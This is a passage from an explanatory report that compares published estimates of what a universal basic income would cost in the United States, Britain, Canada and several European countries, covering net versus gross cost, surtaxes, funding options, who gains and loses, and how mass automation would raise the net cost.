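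They also price a payment at about 150% of the poverty line, $24,000 per adult and $12,000 per child, at a net cost of $1.93 trillion, or 6.59% of GDP. This payment is 50% larger than the poverty-line payment, but its net cost is almost two and a half times as high, because it gives more to households that already gained and puts another 25 million households below their break-even income. With a replacement payment of $53,000, a single adult would break even at $106,000. Most workers would then be net recipients, and few people would be left to pay for them.

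### Whether the net cost is the real cost

Rossbach and Widerquist write that the gross cost is not a cost "in any meaningful sense". Their best argument is that a basic income and a guaranteed income can be the same policy with different bookkeeping.

Mankiw (2019), in *How to Increase Taxes on the Rich (If You Must)*, compares two plans. Under the first, a person with no income receives $1,000 a month, the payment falls by 20 cents for each dollar earned, and a 20% tax on income above $60,000 covers the bill. Under the second, everyone receives $1,000 a month and pays a flat 20% tax on all income. The second plan has a far higher gross cost, but everyone ends up with the same income under both. A person with no income gets $12,000 a year, a person on $60,000 gets nothing after tax is subtracted, and a person on $160,000 pays $20,000. Everyone keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar. When Mankiw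 put the choice to a group of Harvard undergraduates, over 90% preferred the first plan, mainly because it seemed to target the poor and need less tax.

The equivalence holds only if the two schemes take the same amount from each extra dollar at every level of income. The schemes in the earlier 100-adult example did not, so workers kept less of an extra dollar under the basic income. A government that chooses a guaranteed income will usually want to withdraw it quickly, since the point of an income test is to save money. *Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari* compares the two in a model fitted to American incomes and wealth. In that model, a guaranteed income that is generous to the very poor and shrinks quickly as income rises costs 2.3% of GDP and achieves about the same average welfare as the best basic income.

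Harvey, in *The Relative Cost of a Universal Basic Income and a Negative Income Tax*, estimated that ending official poverty in 2002 would have taken $1.69 trillion of extra government spending through a basic income and $826 billion through a guaranteed income, and that both would have affected people's incomes and incentives in the same way. Widerquist's *The BIG misunderstanding about the cost of Universal Basic Income* lists Harvey among many authors who treat the gross cost as if it were the real cost. Harvey's two figures fairly describe what would appear in the government's accounts, but they do not show that a basic income would burden taxpayers twice as much as a guaranteed income.

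The economist Scott Sumner accepts the equivalence but still prefers the gross figure. In Econlib's *The hardest problem in public policy*, he argues that the honest way to describe the tax cost is to assume that everyone gets the payment and that progressive taxes fund all of it. His reason is that high tax rates discourage work, and he points out that GDP per person in high-tax European countries is typically 20% to 40% below the American level. His concern about tax rates is reasonable, but the gross cost is a poor guide to them, since Mankiw's two plans have identical marginal tax rates and very different gross costs.

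The net cost is also a poor guide to work incentives, because it can fall as they weaken. If the surtax were 100% instead of 50%, the parent with one child would break even at $24,000, and at that income would get nothing on balance instead of $12,000. The net cost of the whole scheme would fall sharply, but the family would have no financial reason to earn its first $24,000. In Widerquist's 2017 calculation, cutting the surtax to 25% on household income above $35,000 raised the net cost by about a fifth. The figure of 2.67% of GDP is for a basic income with a 50% surtax, and a reader needs both numbers to judge the scheme.

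### What the 50% leaves out

People would pay the surtax on top of their existing taxes. Rossbach and Widerquist use the example of a couple with two children, whose basic income is $48,000. The 50% surtax and payroll taxes together give the family a marginal tax rate of 57.65%. Income tax raises the rate to 67.65% once they earn more than their $29,200 standard deduction, and to 69.65% from about $54,000. They would then keep about $300 of a $1,000 raise. At $96,000 the surtax stops and the rate drops to 19.65%, though whatever tax pays the remaining net cost would probably raise it again.

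Rossbach and Widerquist reply that the highest rates affect few people over a fairly narrow range of income, and may not discourage work much there. They add that every net recipient pays less tax on balance than before, however high the marginal rate. In their view, rejecting the scheme to protect work incentives would mostly benefit employers. They are right about total tax. If the family above earned $50,000, it would still have about $67,000 after the surtax, payroll tax and income tax. But the range is not narrow in their own example, where the rate is above 67% for about $67,000 of the $96,000 over which the family gains.

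Lowering these rates would raise the net cost. Rossbach and Widerquist leave the cost of a 50% cap to future research, but Widerquist and Arndt estimated something close to it for Britain. They moved net recipients' existing income tax on to richer people so that net recipients' total rate would be 50%. This cost £35 billion, more than three quarters of the scheme's final net cost. Even then, some people who also received housing benefit would have faced rates above 85%, because that benefit shrinks as earnings rise.

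The surtax also applies to existing benefits. The Census figures for household income include Social Security pensions and unemployment benefits, and Rossbach and Widerquist tax the total. A single person who lives on $16,000 of benefits would receive another $16,000, pay $8,000 in surtax and end up with $24,000 instead of $32,000. They explain that they had to do this because of the data, and that it leaves nobody worse off because the surtax never takes more than the basic income.

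Closing old programmes to pay for the scheme would save less than it appears to. If the government stopped this person's $16,000 of benefits, it would also lose the $8,000 of surtax on them, so it would save only $8,000. The 2.67% figure already reflects part of the gain from merging the two systems.

The figure also depends on treating a household as one taxpayer. A couple with a small child and one wage of $53,000 would receive $40,000 in basic income and pay a surtax of $26,500, for a gain of $13,500. If the government instead taxed each person separately and capped the surtax at that person's own basic income, the earner would pay back $16,000 and the family would gain the other $24,000. Separate taxation cannot lower the net cost, and it raises it wherever a person with little income lives with someone who has plenty. Rossbach and Widerquist pool incomes because the data come by household,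 so they also pool the incomes of flatmates, whom a tax office would not treat as a single family.

Rossbach and Widerquist assume that nobody works more or less because of the payment or the surtax. The households that gain pay $1.03 trillion in surtax, so they must have about $2.06 trillion of other income. If that income fell by a tenth, they would pay $103 billion less in surtax and the net cost would rise by 13%, not counting the lost income and payroll taxes. The cash experiments test how much less people actually work. Rossbach and Widerquist also expect some effects to lower the net cost, since employers would have to offer better pay and conditions to keep staff who could afford to leave, and the country would spend less on the damage poverty does. The argument about pay is plausible while employers need people, but it fails if they can buy machines instead.

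Rossbach and Widerquist also leave out a plan for raising the $784 billion, because they want to know what a basic income costs before asking who should pay. They suggest cutting other spending, with the full sum equal to 11.6% of federal spending, or taxing land, pollution, wealth and high incomes. About 210 million people live in households that would not gain. If they shared the cost equally, each would pay roughly $3,700 a year, or nearly $15,000 for a family of four, although Rossbach and Widerquist would put most of it on the richest.

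A reader of Widerquist's online explanation objected that money the government hands back to a taxpayer is still a cost, because it could have paid for roads or medical research. Widerquist replied with the example of a person who has $24,000, pays $12,000 in new tax and gets $12,000 back. That person still has $24,000 and can help pay for roads as easily as before.

This is correct, but only because of the new tax. Widerquist and Arndt agree that if a government paid a basic income without raising any tax, the net cost would equal the gross cost. In the American scheme, the surtax would have to raise about $4.07 trillion a year, more than three quarters of what the federal government now collects in taxes, and the government would still need to find the remaining $784 billion. Most of the surtax would go back to the people who paid it. The government could even settle the surtax and the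 basic income on one tax bill, so that little money moved. But it would need to know every household's income and be able to tax it at 50%, and most of the income it taxed would be wages.

The earlier budget condition works with either figure, but the surtax counts as revenue only when the payment is measured at gross cost. The net cost already has the surtax subtracted, so including the surtax in revenue would count the same money twice.

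### What happens when earnings disappear

If eight of the ten richest people in Fouksman's room lose their money, everyone still gets $2 and the gross cost is still $30, but only two people are left to pay it. They put in $15 each and get $2 back, so the net cost rises from $10 to $26. Fouksman makes the same point about Bill Gates, who would fund other people's payments while rich and become a net recipient if he were suddenly destitute. This is a good feature of a basic income when one person loses their money, but it is expensive when most of the workforce does.

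The same thing happens in Rossbach and Widerquist's formula. A couple with two children who earn $90,000 receive a basic income of $48,000 and pay $45,000 in surtax, so they gain $3,000. If software takes over the better-paid job and their earnings fall to $20,000, they pay $10,000 in surtax and gain $38,000. The family then costs the government almost 13 times as much, although the payment and the tax rate are unchanged. The family is still much worse off, with $58,000 instead of $93,000 before other taxes. For any household below its break-even income, each dollar of lost earnings adds 50 cents to the net cost.

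A mild version of this followed the financial crisis of 2008. Between 2005 and 2010, the number of households that would have gained rose from 50.3 million to 55.9 million, and the net cost rose 17% after inflation, from $809 billion to $946 billion. GDP grew by only 3% over the same years, so the cost rose from 3.86% of GDP to 4.37%. Population growth accounts for a few percentage points of the increase, and the recession probably accounts for most of the rest. By 2015, with more people back in work, the cost had fallen to 3.70% of GDP.

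Mass automation would push the cost much further in the same direction. In the example of 100 adults, the net cost of the basic income under Rossbach and Widerquist's method equals the cost of the guaranteed income with a 50% withdrawal rate. That cost rose from a fifth of the gross cost when 80 people had work to nine tenths when ten did.

The same reasoning gives a rough upper estimate for the whole United States. If nine people in ten had no other income, and the remaining tenth owned enough to be above their break-even income, the net cost of the $16,000 payment would be about $4.4 trillion a year. That is 14.9% of 2024 GDP, or 5.6 times the estimate for today. About 34 million people would have to pay it, at an average of about $129,000 each. They could do so if they received most of the income once paid as wages, and if the government managed to tax it.

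Widerquist's 2017 article makes a similar point about extremely unequal countries, where taxes on a very small part of the population could fund the whole payment and the net cost would be much closer to the gross cost. An automated economy with concentrated ownership would be in the same position. Bourne's method of multiplying the payment by the population greatly overstates the burden in 2026, but it would give nearly the right answer in such an economy.

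Rossbach and Widerquist expect a basic income to keep getting cheaper relative to GDP, as it has for more than half a century. This is reasonable if the economy grows and most households keep earning. Growth that comes from replacing earners also makes a fixed payment smaller relative to output, but it removes the income from which most people would pay it back. In the example where nine people in ten have no other income, GDP would have to reach 5.6 times its 2024 level to bring the cost back down to 2.67% of GDP. Between 1967 and 2024, GDP grew 3.6-fold.

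## The published estimates on one scale

GDP growth also makes it hard to compare estimates from different years. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would have taken about 15% of GDP in 2017 and would take about 10% in 2026, so the two figures seem to conflict when quoted without dates. Many other conflicts between published costs have equally simple causes, such as whether the estimate includes payments to children or has already subtracted a tax.

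### Checking a total

One formula makes gross costs comparable across countries and years:

gross cost as a share of GDP = (payment ÷ GDP per head) × share of the population that receives it

The United States has about 345 million residents and a GDP of about $32 trillion, or roughly $93,000 per head. A payment of $12,000 is 12.9% of GDP per head. Adults make up about 78% of residents, so paying all of them costs 10.1% of GDP. As a check, $12,000 for each of 270 million adults comes to $3.24 trillion, which is also 10.1% of GDP. An error in the total population would not change the result, because it cancels out between GDP per head and the adult share.

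If children receive as much as adults, a payment worth a quarter of GDP per head costs a quarter of GDP in any country and any year.

Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, estimated the cost of the $12,000 payment for 2017, when it would have brought a single adult nearly to the poverty line. Paying it to 252.1 million adults would have cost $3,025 billion, or 15.4% of that year's GDP of about $19.6 trillion. Nominal GDP has since grown by 63% and the number of adults by only 7%, so the same payment would now cost 10.1% of GDP.

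But more than half of that growth in GDP is inflation. Prices have risen by about a third since 2017, so $12,000 then bought roughly what the floor payment of $16,000 buys now, and the floor payment costs 13.5% of GDP. The cost has therefore fallen by about five percentage points of GDP if the payment stays at $12,000, but by only about two if it rises with prices.

Dividing an estimate's total cost by the payment gives the number of people it covers, which is useful when a writer gives no working. Dolan (2019) reports that Robert Greenstein, then president of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, put the cost of $10,000 a year at $3.27 trillion; a Brookings memo (2019) put it at $2.5 trillion. Greenstein's estimate covers all 327 million residents and the Brookings estimate covers only adults, so children account for the whole difference.

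Quartz estimates that a basic income of $10,000 a year would cost $3 trillion, "equivalent to about three-fourths of the federal budget", but doesn't say which year the estimate is for. That ratio implies a budget of $4 trillion, roughly what the federal government spent in 2017. It now spends about $7 trillion. Paying $10,000 to every resident in 2026 would cost $3.45 trillion, or about half of the budget.

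Bourne's estimate of $3.7 trillion a year for $1,000 a month would cover the full amount for 308 million people, well short of the 345 million residents. Half-payments for children would explain the gap almost exactly.

Nicholson writes in *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won't solve the AI jobs apocalypse* that paying every adult in Britain about £400 a month would cost over £200 billion a year. At £4,800 a year each, £200 billion would cover about 42 million people. Britain has about 55 million adults, and paying them all would cost £264 billion, or 8.5% of a GDP of about £3.1 trillion. The lower figure fits a scheme for people of working age, which would exclude pensioners because most of them already receive a larger state pension. Hoynes and Rothstein found that a similar limit in the United States, excluding people over 64, would save a fifth.

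Some figures are too vague to check. In *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment*, Bandoch and Corinth (2026) warn that nationwide cash payments could cost trillions of dollars a year. That could mean a payment of $7,500 per adult, which would cost about 6% of GDP, or a payment seven times as large.

### A payment three times as large

The highest widely cited estimate is 45% of GDP. In December 2025 the columnist Eduardo Porter wrote in the Guardian that paying every American adult the median worker's earnings, $53,000 a year, would cost over $14 trillion. Briefly's *Why universal basic income still can't meet the challenges* repeats the calculation. Porter's figure is for the replacement payment, and the total passes the check.

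Scott Santens, a longtime basic income campaigner, replied in *Eduardo Porter is Still Wrong About UBI and AI* that a basic income is a floor under people's incomes and was never meant to replace their pay. To set his own proposed amount, Santens (2026) starts from a RAND estimate that the bottom 90% of Americans lost out on $3.9 trillion in 2023, allows for growth since then, and divides the money among all adults. This gives each adult about $1,390 a month, and he adds roughly $500 a month for each child. By the formula, his payments would cost about $4.95 trillion a year, or 15% of GDP.

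Porter and Santens disagree about what people would have besides the payment, not about arithmetic. Porter's payment to each adult is just over three times the size of Santens's, but the total cost is slightly less than three times as high because Santens also pays children. An income floor works well for somebody with a full-time or part-time job, but under Santens's proposal a median earner who lost all their pay would have to live on less than a third of it, unless there was another adult in the household. Porter's figure is therefore a poor guide to the basic incomes that campaigners propose today, but it is the relevant one for anybody who promises that automation will leave living standards intact.

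### Benefits the payment could replace

The estimates also differ in which existing programmes the government would stop funding. Hoynes and Rothstein put the cost of the main American transfer programmes at $2.34 trillion a year around 2017. Closing all of them would have covered 77% of the cost of the $12,000 payment. They argue that Social Security pensions, Medicare (health coverage for older people) and Medicaid (health coverage for poor people) would still be necessary, because a flat cash payment meets those needs badly. Closing only the others, such as food aid, tax credits and disability benefits, would cover about a fifth of the cost.

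In *The Economic Impact of a Universal Basic Income*, a Hoover Institution study, Cogan and Heil estimate the cost of replacing all federal transfers with a payment to each household equal to its poverty line. In 2019 that line was $13,300 for a single person under 65 and $25,926 for a family of four. The payments would cost $2,797 billion and the transfers they replace cost $2,777 billion, so on paper the net cost is $20 billion, or 0.1% of GDP.

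Cogan and Heil present this as a case against a basic income. Older people would lose Social Security and Medicare, and government assistance to the poorest fifth of households would fall by more than half. Plans like this have a low net cost because they take away existing help.

They also estimate the cost of a more plausible version, a guaranteed income that shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned and replaces only means-tested and disability programmes. It would cost about $200 billion a year more than the current system, or 0.9% of GDP in 2019. To avoid raising the deficit, the government would have to cut the guarantee to 80% of the poverty line, which would leave some households poor.

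### Taxes that pay for it

Andrew Yang, a candidate for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, proposed paying every adult citizen $1,000 a month and named the taxes that would fund it. Pomerleau went through the plan item by item in *Does Andrew Yang's “Freedom Dividend” Proposal Add Up?*, a 2019 analysis for the Tax Foundation.

| Yang's plan, 2019 | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Payments to 236 million adult citizens | 2,800 |
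| 10% value-added tax | −952 |
| Social Security tax on all wages, with no upper limit | −129 |
| Carbon tax of $40 a tonne | −124 |
| Tax on financial transactions | −78 |
| Capital gains taxed like wages | −7 |
| Savings on benefits that recipients give up | −151 |
| Tax lost because the economy shrinks | +124 |
| Shortfall | 1,482 |

(The items add up to a billion more than the total because of rounding.) The taxes and savings would have funded a little under half of the plan, leaving a gap of 6.9% of GDP.

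Yang's plan would save little on benefits because people on food stamps, cash welfare or disability-related support would have to choose between those benefits and the $1,000. People whose benefits were worth more than $1,000 would keep them, which would save the full cost of the payment. People who took the payment would give up benefits worth less than $1,000, so the saving would be smaller.

The value-added tax (VAT), which companies add to the price of what they sell, is the largest item and one of the least certain. CRFB, a Washington budget group, reports in *Would a 10% VAT Pay for a $1,000 per Month UBI?* that Yang expected the tax to raise $800 billion. CRFB estimates about $600 billion if the tax covers the goods and services that the Congressional Budget Office assumes, and closer to $1.2 trillion if it covers much more. A 10% VAT would fund between a fifth and two-fifths of the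 payments, depending on how many exemptions Congress allowed for items such as rent, food and medical care.

Pomerleau's $952 billion lies between the two. He assumes a base of 66% of GDP, and 10% of that was about $1.4 trillion in 2019. Tax evasion and errors remove 15%, which leaves $1.2 trillion. The rest of the reduction probably comes from lower revenue from other taxes, because a company that pays VAT has less left for its workers and owners, who then owe less income tax.

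Yang's sums balanced mainly because he expected faster growth to bring in $800 billion to $900 billion a year. If that replaced Pomerleau's loss of $124 billion, the shortfall would drop from almost $1.5 trillion to about $500 billion. The Tax Foundation's model instead estimates that output would end up 3% lower, because Yang's taxes would raise the average marginal tax rate on work by 8.6 percentage points and people would work less. Pomerleau grants that the payments might stimulate the economy briefly, but a brief boost could not fund a permanent programme.

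Pomerleau also found a version that would break even, with a payment of $9,000 and a VAT of 22%. The VAT raises only twice as much money as before, although its rate has more than doubled, and the tax revenue lost because the economy is smaller grows to $275 billion.

The estimated effects of a smaller payment depend heavily on how it is funded. The Roosevelt Institute (2017), a left-leaning think tank, modelled a payment of $500 a month to every American adult, once with borrowed money and once with higher taxes on households. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Effect on Households of Different Methods of Financing a UBI* (2018), from a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, re-examined the plan at a cost of $1.5 trillion a year, about 7% of GDP at the time. According to Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Income Support*, borrowing the money would raise federal debt by more than 63.5%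 by 2027. An extra payroll tax of 11.25% would cover the cost without new debt. The two groups disagree about whether borrowing would make the economy larger or smaller, since Roosevelt emphasises the extra spending and Penn Wharton the reduced work and investment.

An 11.25% tax needs about $13.3 trillion of pay to raise $1.5 trillion. American employers paid $12.4 trillion in wages and salaries in 2024, so the tax would now come close to covering the original cost. Automation removes this kind of funding by reducing total pay. If total pay halved, the rate would have to double to raise the same money.

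### One Canadian scheme, three costs

Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer published three very different cost estimates for a single scheme. *A Distributional Analysis of a National Guaranteed Basic Income* (2025) examines a guaranteed income for people of working age, modelled on the Ontario pilot, and puts the gross cost in 2025 at 107 billion Canadian dollars, or about 3.3% of Canada's GDP.

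The gross cost falls to 53 billion, about 1.7% of GDP, if the government assesses income by "economic family" instead of nuclear family. An economic family includes adult children and other relatives who live together, according to Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine. For example, a 23-year-old with no income who lives with parents earning 150,000 dollars would receive nothing if the parents' income counted. If assessed separately, the 23-year-old would receive the full amount for a single person, which was 16,989 dollars in the Ontario pilot.

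This saves a lot of money, but it moves the scheme further from an individual payment. The rule would cut off an adult who cannot afford to move out and lives with well-paid relatives. Even so, Policy Options reports that the cheaper version reduces poverty at least as much, presumably because the money it withholds would mostly have gone to people in comfortable households.

The third cost is the lowest. The Canadian broadcaster CHCH reports that Ottawa would pay a net 3.6 billion to 5 billion dollars, or less than 0.2% of GDP. This figure depends on cuts to other social support. Investment Executive, a financial newspaper, reports that most of the savings come from cutting or changing tax credits for Canadians on low incomes. Much of the gross cost therefore replaces money that poorer households already receive. The lowest earners would still gain an average of 6,100 dollars per family,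 while some higher earners would lose from the tax changes.

Supporters of a basic income make similar subtractions for Britain. Widerquist and Arndt start from a gross cost of £472 billion, an average of about £7,000 per resident. Subtracting what people pay to themselves leaves £139 billion. They then end benefits that the payment can replace without making anyone in the poorest fifth worse off, which leaves £45 billion, about 9.5% of the gross cost. Nicholson's £200 billion is less than half of their gross cost and more than four times their final one.

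### The estimates side by side

The gross and net columns show shares of GDP in the year given in brackets. The 2026 column applies the same payment, in the original dollars or pounds, to today's economy. For the United States, it also allows for growth in the number of recipients.

| Estimate | Country and recipients | Amount a year | Gross cost, % of GDP | Same payment, % of 2026 GDP | Offsets assumed | Net cost, % of GDP | Behaviour changes? |
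|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter, in Briefly (2025) | US, adults | $53,000 | 45 (2025) | 45 | None | 45 | No |
| Hoynes and Rothstein (2019) | US, adults | $12,000 | 15 (2017) | 10 | None | 15 | No |
| Hoynes and Rothstein, with income limit | US, adults below median income | $12,000 | 8 (2017) | 5 | None | 8 | No |
| Brookings (2019) | US, adults | $10,000 | 12 (2019) | 8 | None | 12 | No |
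| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2018) | US, adults | $6,000 | 7 (2018) | 5 | Payroll tax of 11.25%, or none | 0 with the tax, 7 without | Yes |
| Pomerleau (2019) | US, adult citizens | $12,000 | 13 (2019) | 9 | New taxes and some benefit savings | 7 | Yes |
| Cogan and Heil (about 2020) | US, households | $13,300 for one person, $25,926 for four | 13 (2019) | 9 | All federal transfers closed | 0.1 | Estimated separately |
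| *The Cost of Basic Income* (2017) | US, adults and children | $12,000 and $6,000 | 19 (2015) | 12 | 50% surtax on recipients | 3 | No |
| Nicholson (2026) | UK, adults | £4,800 | 6 (2026) | 6 | None | 6 | No |
| Widerquist and Arndt (2023) | UK, adults and children | About £7,000 on average | 17 (2023) | 15 | Recipients' own taxes, then replaceable benefits | 5, then 1.7 | No |
| Parliamentary Budget Officer (2025) | Canada, working-age families on low incomes | Ontario pilot rates | 3.3 or 1.7 (2025) | 3.2 or 1.6 | Other support and tax credits cut | Under 0.2, federal only | Costed separately |

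The American schemes that pay about $12,000 to everybody have gross costs of 13% to 19% of GDP in the year of each estimate, and 9% to 12% in 2026. The remaining spread comes mostly from how the schemes treat children and non-citizens. Their net costs range from 0.1% to 15%, so almost all of the dispute about the cost of a poverty-level payment is about what to subtract from the gross cost.

Few of the estimates allow for people changing how much they work. In those that do, the effect is modest next to that of the other choices. Pomerleau's $124 billion is about 4% of the gross cost of Yang's plan. Cogan and Heil assume that when take-home pay for an extra hour drops by 10%, a household's main earner works 1.5% to 3.5% fewer hours. They find that total work falls by 2.6% under their version with a 50% withdrawal rate. Those responses come from studies of today's labour market, where most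 adults can find a job, so they would be of little use for predicting the effect in a society where few people were offered one.

### From $3,025 billion to $539 billion

Hoynes and Rothstein's estimate and Widerquist's (2017) differ the most among those for nearly the same payment. Both are for plans that pay each American adult $12,000. Hoynes and Rothstein put the cost at $3,025 billion and call such schemes enormously expensive. The World Economic Forum (2018) reports Widerquist's figure as an additional $539 billion a year, less than 3% of GDP.

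| Step | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Hoynes and Rothstein: $12,000 for 252.1 million adults in 2017 | 3,025 |
| Use the population of 2015, with about 4 million fewer adults | −50 |
| Add $6,000 for each of about 74 million children | +440 |
| Widerquist's gross cost | 3,415 |
| Subtract the surtax that people pay, up to the value of their own payment | −2,876 |
| Widerquist's net cost | 539 |

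The gap would be even wider if Hoynes and Rothstein had included children. Widerquist's scheme is more generous and has a higher gross cost, but its net cost is lower, entirely because of the 50% surtax.

Hoynes and Rothstein's version for adults with below-median incomes costs $1,512 billion, about halfway between the two. They use it to approximate a payment that phases out gradually around the median. It still gives a single adult with $20,000 of other income the full $12,000. Under Widerquist's surtax, that person would pay back $10,000 and keep $2,000. This is why excluding the richer half of the population saves so much less than taxing everyone who receives the payment.

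Hoynes and Rothstein do not dispute the logic behind Widerquist's subtraction. They describe a basic income with a flat tax as equivalent, in accounting terms, to a negative income tax, and they say the effect on work depends on the payment and the tax together. But their programme has no surtax, and they say funding it without cutting other programmes would require nearly doubling federal tax revenue. Widerquist assumes the surtax has already passed in his $539 billion estimate, and Rossbach and Widerquist's later calculation showed that the estimate was too low even on that assumption.

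### Where the spread comes from

Porter estimates the cost of a basic income at 45% of GDP, and Rossbach and Widerquist estimate it at 2.67%. Cutting Porter's payment of $53,000 per adult to Rossbach and Widerquist's $16,000 lowers the cost to 13.6%. Rossbach and Widerquist also include $8,000 for each child and measure the cost against the smaller GDP of 2024, which raises it to 16.6%. Counting the net cost instead of the gross cost then lowers it to 2.67%.

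Payment size therefore accounts for about 31 of the 42 points, or roughly three-quarters of the spread. The switch from gross to net accounts for 14 points, or a third. Together they exceed 42 points because the children and the older GDP figure raise the cost by three points. Neither estimate assumes benefit cuts, so these account for none of the spread.

If Cogan and Heil's 0.1% is the low end instead, payment size explains about 70% of the spread and closing existing programmes explains the other 30%.

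Measuring in points gives the most weight to the step that starts from the largest number. Proportionally, the smaller payment divides the cost by 3.3 and the surtax by 6.2, so accounting matters more. The order of the steps also matters. Subtracting a surtax from Porter's $53,000 payment would save a much smaller proportion of the cost, because most workers would be net recipients.

Automation would reduce the part of the difference between the estimates that comes from accounting. If nine people in ten had no other income, the net cost of Rossbach and Widerquist's payment would rise from 2.67% of GDP to about 15%, by the rough upper estimate above. Excluding plans that abolish pensions and public health insurance, costs would then range from about 15% of GDP for a floor payment to 45% for a replacement payment, and nearly all of the difference would come from the size of the payment.

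## Who gains and who pays if today's taxes fund it

A basic income of $16,000 a year for every adult could leave pensioners poorer or better off, even at the same total cost, depending on whether the government funds it with money from existing benefits, a higher income tax or a higher tax on consumption.

### The same payment, funded three ways

Suppose a retired American receives a Social Security pension of $23,000 a year and public health cover worth about $17,000, while a disabled person receives $17,000 a year in disability insurance and also has public health cover. These benefit amounts are averages from Hoynes and Rothstein, raised by a third for inflation since about 2017. A childless couple together earn $40,000 a year and receive no benefits. A high earner who lives alone has a salary of $200,000 and spends $120,000 a year.

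If the government closed all the main benefit programmes, including public health insurance, it would save about three quarters of the cost of the floor payment, going by Hoynes and Rothstein's totals. A 6% income tax could cover the rest. If it kept every benefit, it could raise the necessary $4.3 trillion with a flat 25% tax on private income, provided the taxed income came to a little over half of GDP. Alternatively, it could add a 25% tax to the price of most goods and services, on roughly the base that Pomerleau assumed for Yang's value-added tax.

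The table shows the $16,000 per adult minus lost benefits and new tax, assuming that nobody changes how much they work or save.

| How the government funds it | Pensioner | Disabled claimant | Low-paid couple | High earner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing benefits, plus 6% income tax | −$7,000 and health cover | −$1,000 and health cover | +$29,600 | +$4,000 |
| 25% income tax | +$16,000 | +$16,000 | +$22,000 | −$34,000 |
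| 25% consumption tax | +$8,200 | +$9,400 | +$17,600 | −$8,000 |

Closing benefits hurts the people least able to earn the money back. The pensioner's whole basic income would not buy the health insurance they had lost, while the high earner would have more money than before.

The consumption tax takes much less from the high earner than the income tax does, because it doesn't tax their savings until they spend them. It takes more from the pensioner and the disabled claimant, who spend everything they receive, including the benefits they already had. If the government raised pensions to match the higher prices, as it does each year for ordinary inflation, the pensioner would gain $12,800 instead of $8,200, but the tax would have to be higher.

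Borrowing the money would spare all of these people at first, but later taxpayers would owe the interest. Savers who bought the extra government bonds would also have less to invest in factories and data centres.

### Who receives benefits now

Closing benefits produces such uneven results because American benefits go mostly to a few groups. Hoynes and Rothstein calculated the average benefits, excluding health insurance, that four types of household received in 2016. They adjusted for household size by counting each additional person over 14 as half an adult and each younger child as 0.3. Households with an older member received $12,600 per adjusted person, those with a disabled member $8,000, those with children $2,200 and all others $500.

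If the government shared this money equally, most of it would move from older and disabled people to younger, healthier people without children, many of them on middle incomes. Hoynes and Rothstein also expect a smaller shift from people with low earnings to people with none, because tax credits for workers make up much of the help poor families get. In 2017 the largest of these credits paid a family with two children up to about $5,500 a year, and nothing to a parent without earnings.

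These findings count against replacing benefits with a basic income today, but they also show that the current system would cope poorly with mass job losses. The typical household with no children and no older or disabled members received less than $250 per adjusted person, even at the lowest earnings. A childless 40-year-old who loses a job to software belongs to this group. Unemployment insurance, which Hoynes and Rothstein leave out of these averages, would help for a limited time. A parent who lost a low-paid job would lose the tax credit as well as the wage.

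### Budget-neutral schemes in four European countries

European countries give working-age people more help, so they have more to redistribute. The simplest reform would divide the cash benefits they now pay to people of working age equally among everyone below retirement age. *Basic Income as a Policy Option* (2017), a technical note from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, concludes that each person would get far less than the poverty line.

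Browne and Immervoll (2018), in *Mechanics of replacing benefit systems with a basic income*, describe in full a larger reform that also changes taxes, which the OECD first presented in a 2017 policy brief. Using a computer model, they applied the 2015 tax and benefit rules of Britain, Finland, France and Italy to a sample of real households in each country. Their basic income went to everyone below retirement age and replaced unemployment benefit, minimum-income support, in-work benefits, family benefits, student grants and early-retirement pensions. It was taxable, and people also lost their tax-free allowance, so they paid tax from the first euro or pound they earned.

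The simulated scheme protected two of the people in the American example, because pensioners kept their incomes and disabled claimants kept any benefit worth more than the new payment. Tenants kept their housing benefit, although the basic income counted as income when the government assessed them for it.

Browne and Immervoll started with a payment equal to each country's minimum-income benefit for a single person, then adjusted it until the reform cost the government nothing. They set the poverty line at half the median household income.

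| Country | Monthly payment per adult, after tax | Share of poverty line | Extra tax, % of GDP | Poverty before | Poverty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | €527 | 49% | 10.2 | 7% | 8% |
| France | €456 | 50% | 5.6 | 6% | 9% |
| Italy | €158 | 21% | 2.0 | 13% | 13% |
| Britain | £230 | 33% | 6.1 | 10% | 15% |

Taxes rise by up to a tenth of GDP, yet poverty does not fall in any of the four countries, mainly because the payment is far below the poverty line. Anyone who previously lived entirely on a more generous benefit therefore ends up poor. In Britain, 7% of people in working-age households fall into poverty and 2% escape it.

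People in their late fifties and early sixties lose most often, because many of them live on early-retirement pensions linked to their former pay. Unemployed people with insurance lose for the same reason, especially in France and Italy. Low-income single parents lose because a flat payment per person includes nothing extra for raising a child alone. *The OECD and the problems of basic income*, from Finland's benefits agency Kela, also identifies early pensioners and low-income single parents as losers in Finland.

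Couples without children often gain, since existing systems pay a couple less than they pay two single people. Middle-income households in France, Finland and Britain also tend to gain, because they earn too much for current means-tested help. In Italy most people at every income level gain, because existing benefits don't reach many households, and even €158 a month is an improvement for them.

Britain does worst because it has few generous insurance benefits to close. Closing its benefits saves little compared with the cost of paying everybody, so Browne and Immervoll had to set the payment 28% below the existing minimum-income benefit. To match that benefit, the government would have had to abolish the allowance and raise every income tax rate by a quarter, nearly doubling its revenue from income tax and social contributions.

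In Britain, inequality falls slightly even though poverty rises by half. Some of the poorest households do not claim the means-tested benefits they are entitled to, and an automatic payment reaches them. Other households probably fall from just above the poverty line to just below it, which raises the poverty count without changing overall inequality much. The failure of existing benefits to reach people is the best argument for universality in the European evidence. In about half of OECD countries, fewer than 50% of active jobseekers receive unemployment support.

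Browne and Immervoll assume that nobody changes how much they work, but they calculate how a basic income would change the reward for working. They use the participation tax rate, the share of a new worker's pay lost to tax or reduced benefits. For a Finnish parent who takes a job at two thirds of the average wage while their partner stays at home with two children, the rate falls by 26 percentage points, because the family no longer loses minimum-income support. For a childless Finn on the same wage whose partner already works, it rises by 20 points, because the couple had no such support to lose and the new worker pays tax on every euro. Earlier studies that allowed for changes in how much people work found that married women would work less.

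They also object that spending on a basic income, unlike spending on unemployment benefit, does not rise in a recession. This is true of the gross cost, but the net cost rises when people lose their jobs, as the American estimates for the years after 2008 show.

### When people work and save differently

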